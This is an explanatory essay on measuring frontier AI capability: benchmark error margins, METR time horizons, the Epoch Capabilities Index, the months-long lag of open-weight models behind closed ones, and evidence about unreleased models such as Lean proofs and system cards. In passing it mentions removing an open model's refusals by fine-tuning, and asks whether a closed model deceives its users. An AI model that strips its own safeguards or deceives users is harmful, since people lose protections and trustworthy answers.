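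Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows the margin of error, because the tasks on which they agree drop out of the comparison. Suppose both models solve 67 of the 100 tasks, neither solves 18, only the second solves 12, and only the first solves 3. The difference is still 9 points, but the margin of error falls to about 7, so the second model is probably better at tasks of this kind. Comparing closed models this way costs nothing extra, as long as the tester saves the result for each task as well as the total.

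### When the hard tasks run out

A test stops separating the leading models once they solve nearly everything in it. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapted score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 0.1 points because it was already near the maximum, while the standard score rose by 7.6 points. Two models that both score close to 100% may be equally good, or one may be far better at problems the test doesn't include.

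When a test becomes too easy for models, researchers usually make a harder one. Understanding AI describes how they followed MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with the more difficult Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. But scores on the two tests are hard to compare. Researchers can address this by combining many benchmarks into an index or by rating every task on a common scale.

METR's scale is the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish much faster. In simplified form, the calculation fits this curve to the results:

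chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

Estimating *h* requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and the margin of error becomes very wide. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two intervals overlap from 5.3 hours to more than 20.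 Opus 4.6 was probably better, since errors in the suite tend to affect both models in the same direction, but it is very unclear from these figures how much better.

A handful of tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, so solving one or two more would raise a model's time horizon significantly. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or exercises in training AI models, and developers can train a model on many similar tasks without seeing METR's questions. A high score would then reflect real ability at those tasks, but it would be weaker evidence of ability at other kinds of work.

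The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined METR's figures for how long tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So METR's data are better evidence that models are improving quickly than that any particular model has, say, a 12-hour horizon.

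METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The report covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

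Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did poorly on the judgement tasks. In one, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These additions are hard enough that the leading models can fail again, but they make the results less precise. Few people have time for a task that takes weeks, so testers have to estimate more of the human times, and Cotra had already said such guesses added noise to the older suite. Open-ended work also needs human markers, who are slow and may disagree. That limits the number of attempts, and a few failures prove little. If markers reject all of 20 designs, for instance, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

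The judgement tasks also show why a tie at the top of an easier test shouldn't count as proof that the models are equal. If several models get the top score, the tester should report that the test can't rank them, then look for tasks that some of them fail.

### Repeating the test later

Testers can detect later changes to the service by repeating the test, but only if they have kept the prompts, harness, settings and original answers. If the score has changed by more than its margin of error, the service or the tester's own software may have changed. Repeating the test on an open-weight model saved on the tester's computer helps show which. If that model's score has also changed, the harness is probably at fault; if not, the developer or provider has probably changed something.

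Once the developer retires a version of a model, outsiders can no longer confirm earlier test results or try a better harness on that version. Testers can publish the model's full answers so that others can at least check the marking.

With open weights, a second team can rerun the test on the same files, remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, or spend ten times as much on elicitation. If it gets a higher score, the gain must come from the new setup or from chance, since both teams started from the same weights. A low score becomes more informative as more teams try and fail to raise it, but it never becomes a strict upper limit on the model's ability.

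This advantage depends on running the model from its published files. Few groups have the hardware to do that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so many will test it through a hosting company's API and face the same doubts about what is answering. Unlike testers of Fable 5.2, they can settle those doubts by comparing their provider's answers with reference answers, which any group with the hardware can generate from the published files.

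## Calculating how far a closed model is ahead of open-weight models

How far a closed model is ahead of the best open-weight model indicates how much of the closed frontier researchers can study on their own machines. Published estimates range from about three to ten months, and much of the variation comes from how people calculate them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A direct comparison needs tests that both models have taken, and leading models often take different ones. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It then predicts

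expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise as models improve.

Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and an older model scored 50% on A and 18% on B. If A's difficulty is 140, the older model's capability is also 140, and its 18% on B puts B's difficulty at 155. A new model tested only on A that scored 73% then gets a capability of 150, and another tested only on B that scored 50% gets 155. The model tested on B is 5 points ahead, although the two new models have no test in common. The real calculation estimates these values for all the models and benchmarks at once, using the values that best fit the scores.

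Like Celsius, the scale needs two fixed points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. Artificial Analysis also uses item response theory for its Progress Index, according to its comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, but the numbers on that scale are different.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at web research gets a middling score that describes neither skill. It also assumes that a benchmark is equally hard for every model, which is false if one model was trained on the questions or run with a better harness. Finally, it relies on older models' results to link old tests to new ones. If only a few models have results on both, a fluke in those results shifts the score of every model tested on the new one.

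Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 134.84 in Epoch's October 2025 table and 140.60 in its May 2026 table, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. Anyone subtracting one score from another should take both from the same table. Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, uses a different scale.

### Lag in months and gap in points

The lag of an open-weight model is the time between two releases:

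lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high

The gap compares the leaders on a single day:

gap = best closed model's score − best open-weight model's score

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.60. The first closed model in Epoch AI's May table to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. The best closed model before it, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.21. The lag was therefore 153 days, or about five months. The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, 6.1 points more than Kimi K2.6.

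Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The gap in scores jumped to nearly 7.8 points, but the lag grew by only three days because it is counted from the release of an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. A lag therefore doesn't measure how far ahead the newest closed model is.

The uncertainty ranges of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro overlap between about 155 and 159, but this doesn't mean the models are equal. Some errors move both scores in the same direction, so the difference between the scores can be more certain than either score alone. To allow for this, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of its benchmark results, recalculates every score, and checks which model is ahead each time.

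Epoch's published average uses those recalculations. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model up to that day and looked back for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This meant that the open-weight model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this rule, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

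The 5% rule can greatly change the calculated lag of a single model. Kimi K2.6 scored 2.6 points less than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader until 5 February 2026. If it still beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 10% of the recalculations, but beat the leaders released on 5 February in fewer than 5%, its lag would be 75 days instead of 153. The rule favors open-weight models when the scores are uncertain, and favors them more as the scores get noisier. That is reasonable for deciding whether an open-weight model might have caught up, but six months is a better best guess at the lag.

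Even without the 5% rule, a small correction to a model's score can change the lag a great deal. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 points in the May table, just under GPT-5's 150. GPT-5 was therefore the first closed model to score at least as high, and the lag was 243 days. In a later table from Epoch AI, GLM-5.1 scored 150.67 points, just above GPT-5 Pro, so the first closed model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro and the lag was 140 days. A revision of less than one point had this effect because closed models had barely improved between August and November 2025.

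### Why the published estimates differ

Epoch AI lists most of its estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models on one page, *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka and the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* both use Artificial Analysis scores. Another analysis used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, to measure how long open-weight models took to match each score a closed model had reached.

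| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
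| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Some of these figures are averages over months or years, and others describe one strong model. Raschka's three-month figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an unusually strong release. Willison noted that at launch it was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's main index. A lag measured on the day of such a release will usually be shorter than an average that also covers the weeks before it.

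The measured lag depends on the choice of tests, even for a single model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. On the ECI, it scored 152.72, a level first reached among closed models by Gemini 3 Pro, which was 210 days (6.9 months) old. The lag on the ECI was therefore about twice as long. AISI's range for cybersecurity, four to seven months, overlaps with most of the range between these two figures.

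The lag differs by about as much between public and private tests. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models probably train harder for public tests than developers of closed models. If so, public tests understate the lag. Private tests are biased in the other direction. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the developers, and some hosts serve slightly worse versions of the models. OpenAI also had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have raised its closed models' scores. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks is probably closer to the private figure of eight to ten months than to the public one, but the private figure may be somewhat too long.

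Cybersecurity results also vary from test to test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Epoch's broader cybersecurity index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, a lag that doesn't show in the CyberGym result. Fable 5's safeguards may also have lowered its score. CAISI, the American government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

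An open-weight model can have more than one release date, and the choice affects its measured lag. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, so its lag is shorter when measured to the announcement than to the date the public could download the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released 12 days after its API launched. A researcher who needs the weights should use the later date.

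The estimates also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on its tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows the lag falling, from a peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. But the 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, though its two estimates cover very different periods.

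### What GPT-4's long lead shows

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay in first place, at just over three months, Epoch AI found.

The next table gives the time between the releases of a leading closed model and the first open-weight model to match it, using the scores in Epoch's May table. An open-weight model that Epoch hasn't scored may have matched the closed model sooner.

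| Closed model | Released | ECI | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 | Llama 3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 | 16.3 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.83 | Qwen3-235B (July version), 25 July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.27 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |

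These times are longer than most of the published lags because they are measured forward from the release of a leading closed model to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Kimi K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 but was slightly better. The first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's level was Gemini 3 Pro, so measuring back from Kimi K2.6 gives a lag of five months. The longer, forward-looking figures are the better guide to when the public will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one.

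The difference was extreme for Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta. It came out more than 16 months after GPT-4 but only 33 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first closed model at its level. It scored 129.05 points, less than a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both lags are correct, and they differ so much because the best closed score had risen by just four points in those 16 months. Open-weight models that matched GPT-4 more than a year late were therefore almost level with the best closed models by then.

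*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the slow progress partly to OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, cheaper and faster rather than more capable. GPT-4 had also finished training 218 days before its release, according to the analysis, so OpenAI had the model for almost two years before outsiders could download an equally capable one.

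GPT-4's lead shows that open-weight developers can take more than a year to match a closed model, so four months, or any other average, won't hold for every model. It also shows that a long lag may result as much from slow progress at the frontier as from weak open-weight models.

### Months or points when progress speeds up

A gap in points can be converted into approximate months by dividing it by the speed of the frontier:

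months ≈ 12 × gap / points gained per year

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, Kimi K2.6's gap of 6.1 points equals 5.3 months, close to the five months counted from the release dates. Epoch's average gap for early 2026, 8 points, equals 6.9 months at that rate, or 16 months at 6 points a year.

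The lag in months can therefore shrink because closed models are improving faster, even if their lead in ability stays the same. If the frontier sped up to 28 points a year and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would halve to 3.4 months. If the lag stayed at four months while the frontier sped up, the gap would grow. Reporting only the lag in months during a period of rapid progress makes closed models' advantage look smaller than it is.

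Points don't carry over from one index to another. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 at 54, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57 and GPT-5.5 at 60, so Gemini was halfway between the other two. On the ECI, Gemini was three-quarters of the way from Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5.5.

A point may not represent the same difference in capability from one version of an index to the next. In October 2025, Epoch reported an average gap of about 7 points and compared it to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, o3 and GPT-5 are only 2.7 points apart. The rise in the gap from 7 points to 8 is therefore very weak evidence that closed models have pulled further ahead, especially since Epoch gives the newer figure a range of 7 to 11.

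The practical meaning of an 8-point lead is also hard to see. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, so if the open-weight model scores 90%, the closed one should score about 95%. A gap this small on short tasks can determine whether a model is useful for long ones. If a job takes 20 steps of this difficulty in a row and one failure ruins it, the open-weight model will finish 12% of the time and the closed model 38%.

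Cloutier and colleagues object to putting models from different years on one scale. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because its designers build it to distinguish between the models of their time, and it loses its value once developers learn to do well on it. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. The benchmarks for early models include school mathematics and short programming problems, and those for agents include long software and research tasks.

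Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1-405B, in July 2024. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

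The objection to a single scale is sound for comparisons across many years. The ECI can link a school mathematics test to a long programming task through models tested on both, but the link doesn't prove that the two measure the same ability. The objection matters much less for a lag of five months, because both models were mostly given the same kinds of tests.

The claim that catch-up times halve is weaker, because it depends on three eras and on which closed model opens each one. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the agent era, and the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5.2 was GLM-5.2, after six months. If GPT-5.2 opened that era instead, the catch-up time would fall from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third. Catching up with the first model of an era also doesn't mean catching up with the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5,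 Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Measuring the lead in months is better for planning, for example when a government wants to know how long it has before anyone can download a model with a certain hacking skill. Index points are better for judging how much more a closed model can do today, and results on particular tasks are better still. An estimate is most useful when it includes both kinds of measure, along with the index, the models and the dates used.

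### Using open-weight models to study the closed frontier

Every lag in the table of published estimates is under 12 months. By the Frontier Model Forum's one-year rule, the best open-weight models are therefore frontier models too, and research on them is frontier AI research. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, the newsletter Interconnects called it "a true frontier model" and the closest that open-weight models had come to the leaders since DeepSeek R1.

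Open-weight models are most useful for showing the minimum that closed models can do. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The leading closed models were six to seven months ahead in cybersecurity overall, so outsiders could conclude without Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission that those models could very probably do the same with their safeguards off.

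A tester can also directly measure the gap between a closed model and a downloaded open-weight model by running both on the same new tasks. If a closed model clearly beats the best open-weight model on a broad set of new tasks, it is very likely among the leading models. If it doesn't, its developer's claim to be at the frontier needs other evidence.

But open-weight models can't show the newest closed models' latest abilities, which are often the ones that matter most. Interconnects says open-weight models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Six months is a long time when the frontier is moving quickly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about six months apart, and they are 6.6 points apart on the ECI.

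Equal scores don't guarantee equal usefulness or similar behaviour either. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. A researcher who examines Kimi's internals may learn how models of that kind reason, but Anthropic trained Fable on different data and with different methods. The researcher can't determine from Kimi whether Fable deceives its users, for example, even if the two models have the same score.

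These lags are also measured only against the best closed models available to the public, so open-weight models are probably further behind the models that laboratories have not released. Studying open-weight models is a good way to learn what the best closed models could do three to ten months ago, but it reveals little about advances made in the last month.

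## Judging an unreleased model from company statements and published results

Outsiders can't use an internal-only model, and only selected organisations can use a partner-only one. Everyone else has to judge these models by what they have produced and what people with access report. The table ranks this evidence from most to least reliable.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What could distort it | What would support it |
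|---|---|---|---|
| A result anyone can check, such as a proof | The model produced this result, with whatever help it had | The company may publish only its successes | The prompts, the cost and the number of attempts |
| A system card | How the model did on a range of tests that the developer describes | The developer chooses the tests and may have a launch or a delay to justify | Outsiders' scores on the same tests after release |
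| A single company measurement | The model's place on one scale, usually beside the company's older models | The company can choose a flattering scale | A second measure that uses different data |
| A named employee's statement | What that person will defend in public | Enthusiasm, publicity, or shares in the company | Outside experts' verdict on the same claim |
| An anonymous report | Several insiders believe something | The sources' aims and the reporter's choice of sources | Documents, scores or a checkable result |

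The order reflects how much an outsider has to take on trust, not how much of a model's ability the evidence covers. A proof that is almost beyond doubt may concern only one problem, while an anonymous source may be describing everything a model can do.

### Proofs that outsiders can check

In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and published the model's answers. Three former medallists had marked the answers for OpenAI, and any good mathematician could check their marking. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI's statement that the model had worked under exam conditions, without the internet or hints.

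Research proofs are much harder to mark, so AI companies now often supply them in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that readers then have to trust the kernel instead of the model. It no longer matters whether the model that wrote the proof often makes things up.

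People still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the theorem they care about. If a file defined "prime" wrongly, its proof could be valid but apply to the wrong numbers. They also have to check that the proof doesn't assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. Both checks are manageable even for a huge proof, because the statement and the list of axioms are usually short.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, depended on this kind of checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 after working with an unreleased research version of Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s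 Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages and had not yet written a conventional paper.

Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of the proof's code passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. No journal could referee that much code by hand. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the Lean language and its main library, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Outsiders can therefore be as sure as Anthropic that the theorem is true, even though they have never used the model.

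### Attempts, cost and human help

A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. A model that succeeds once in 300 runs could produce the same proof as one that succeeds every time.

OpenAI disclosed more than usual in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model solved about 18% of the problems if each manuscript solved a different one, or about 9% if each family solved only one. Either rate would be remarkable for research problems, but outsiders could not have calculated it from the manuscripts without also knowing how many problems the model was given.

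Many of those manuscripts, but not all, have formal versions in Lean. OpenAI acknowledged that results without one might have problems, and promised to fix any quickly. A mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doubted that everything had been properly checked. For now, the formal proofs are much better evidence than the manuscripts without them, and 722 is an upper limit on the number of correct manuscripts.

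Outsiders also have to rely on the company for how much compute or money a proof took. OpenAI reported that the October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers ten earlier results from an internal version of Astra, and reports that the tokens needed to find all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. It isn't clear whether that sum includes failed runs on these problems or on others that OpenAI left out.

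Earlier in 2026, for example, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that staff encouraged the model to "believe in yourself" after an initial run failed, and that the improvement took 31 million output tokens, about 60 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) and a day and a half. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about $1,240. Anthropic published a formal proof of the new bound, but the proof doesn't record the failed run or the encouragement.

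Human help is even harder to measure. OpenAI said nearly all the October papers came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, although a person edited one to make it easier to read. People had worked with the model to write up the ten Astra results. In his account of the Riemann proof, Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert contributed so much, it would be a mistake to assume the model would have found the proof alone.

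People can also disagree about whose ideas went into a proof, which Lean can't settle even when it confirms the theorem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster complained and hastily published a version of his own related work with Alpöge after OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the problem in September 2026.

A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and compute behind each result. Outsiders could then compare a success with the resources it required. The panel also wants companies to stop using private models to attempt hard mathematical problems, because it fears a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of other researchers.

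### From one skill to general ability

Most definitions of a frontier model require general ability, and proving theorems is only one skill. It also suits AI unusually well, because the proof checker Lean can reject a wrong answer and the model can then try again. Legal and management work rarely has a checker like that.

Outsiders can test whether an unreleased model is better than the public ones by giving the best public model the same problems, budget and amount of expert guidance. The test works only if the public model had no access to the published proof, in training or online. If the public model fails repeatedly, the unreleased model probably has an advantage, at least in mathematics.

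After a model is released, outsiders can check whether its early results reflected broader ability. OpenAI described the internal Astra as its "next major model" and later released GPT-6 Astra, which scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. The mathematical results had been an early sign of a model that was also much better at unfamiliar games. However, the internal version may have differed from the released one, and one case can't establish that mathematical results always predict other abilities.

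### Named employees who can be wrong in public

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main archive of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already published, and the executive deleted the claim, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*.

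The next claim held up better. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), where it acknowledged that expert review is needed to establish whether such proofs are correct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said six were probably right and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

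In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed the question in 1946. This time Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified the result.

Outsiders could correct the two earlier claims because each was about a specific set of problems, so experts knew what to look up or mark. A statement that nobody can test yet deserves much less weight. For example, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown predicted in September 2026 that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in important fields. He may turn out to be right, but his prediction doesn't show what any existing model can do.

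### Mythos Preview on two indexes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published a system card for it, although only partners could use the model. The card includes a chart of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a rise of about 8 points in the 61 days between the two announcements.

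Anthropic's best models had previously gained about 13.6 points a year, or 2.3 points in 61 days. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above its old trend line, or roughly five months ahead of schedule. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the jump as about six months of progress in two months. But he also notes that Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview on its own index, and that outsiders who estimated one found the model on trend.

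The two findings look contradictory, but they come from the same data. The outsiders had no test results of their own. They converted Anthropic's AECI scores to Epoch's scale so that they could place Mythos Preview beside models from OpenAI and Google. Suppose the conversion was a straight line:

estimated ECI = *a* + *b* × AECI

Mythos Preview's jump then becomes 8*b* points, and Anthropic's earlier pace becomes 13.6*b* points a year. Dividing the jump by the pace gives 0.59 years, or about seven months of progress, whatever the value of *b*, so a conversion of this kind can't make the jump disappear.

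More likely, the two findings differ because they use different trend lines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while the outsiders compared it with the best models from every company. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index. A company that is behind can make an unusually large jump by its own standards and only catch up with the industry trend.

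Even a small error in the conversion could matter. Todd had heard that Anthropic mistakenly set the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the original, to 130, which would make its scores slightly too high. Anthropic's December figures give the original 130 and the update 133. If what Todd heard was right, the April and December AECI scores are on different scales.

Two indexes can also disagree because they contain different tests. Todd's best guess is that the AECI includes more coding and more long tasks that models do on their own, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are 6.5 points apart on the AECI but 4.4 apart in Epoch's May 2026 table. A company may also inflate the index unintentionally by training harder for the skills its internal benchmarks measure.

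Epoch AI found a similar disagreement when it looked for a general acceleration in AI. Progress sped up on three measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, but scores on a fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that recent training had not focused on such conditions. An index can therefore show a real jump in the work it covers without there being a similar jump in other work.

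In April 2026 an outsider could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model and very probably among the best anywhere, since both readings of the data support that. There was much weaker support for the claim that AI progress had sped up. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on whether the new trend began with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the earlier trend line.

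Todd thinks the most plausible explanation is a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep making increases like that every two months.

Anthropic also asked its staff how much the model helped them, and on average they reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true figure at about 1.6 times. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Employees can misjudge their own productivity even though they know the model better than outsiders do.

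### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Companies can also measure a model before it becomes a product. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. Here it is about 2.15, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

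Loss is appealing for judging unreleased models because measuring it requires no product, harness or safeguards. It also keeps falling in small steps after scores on ordinary benchmarks have reached their maximum. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a common measure and published OpenAI's record, while acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

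GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) reproduces a chart that continues past GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased OpenAI model.

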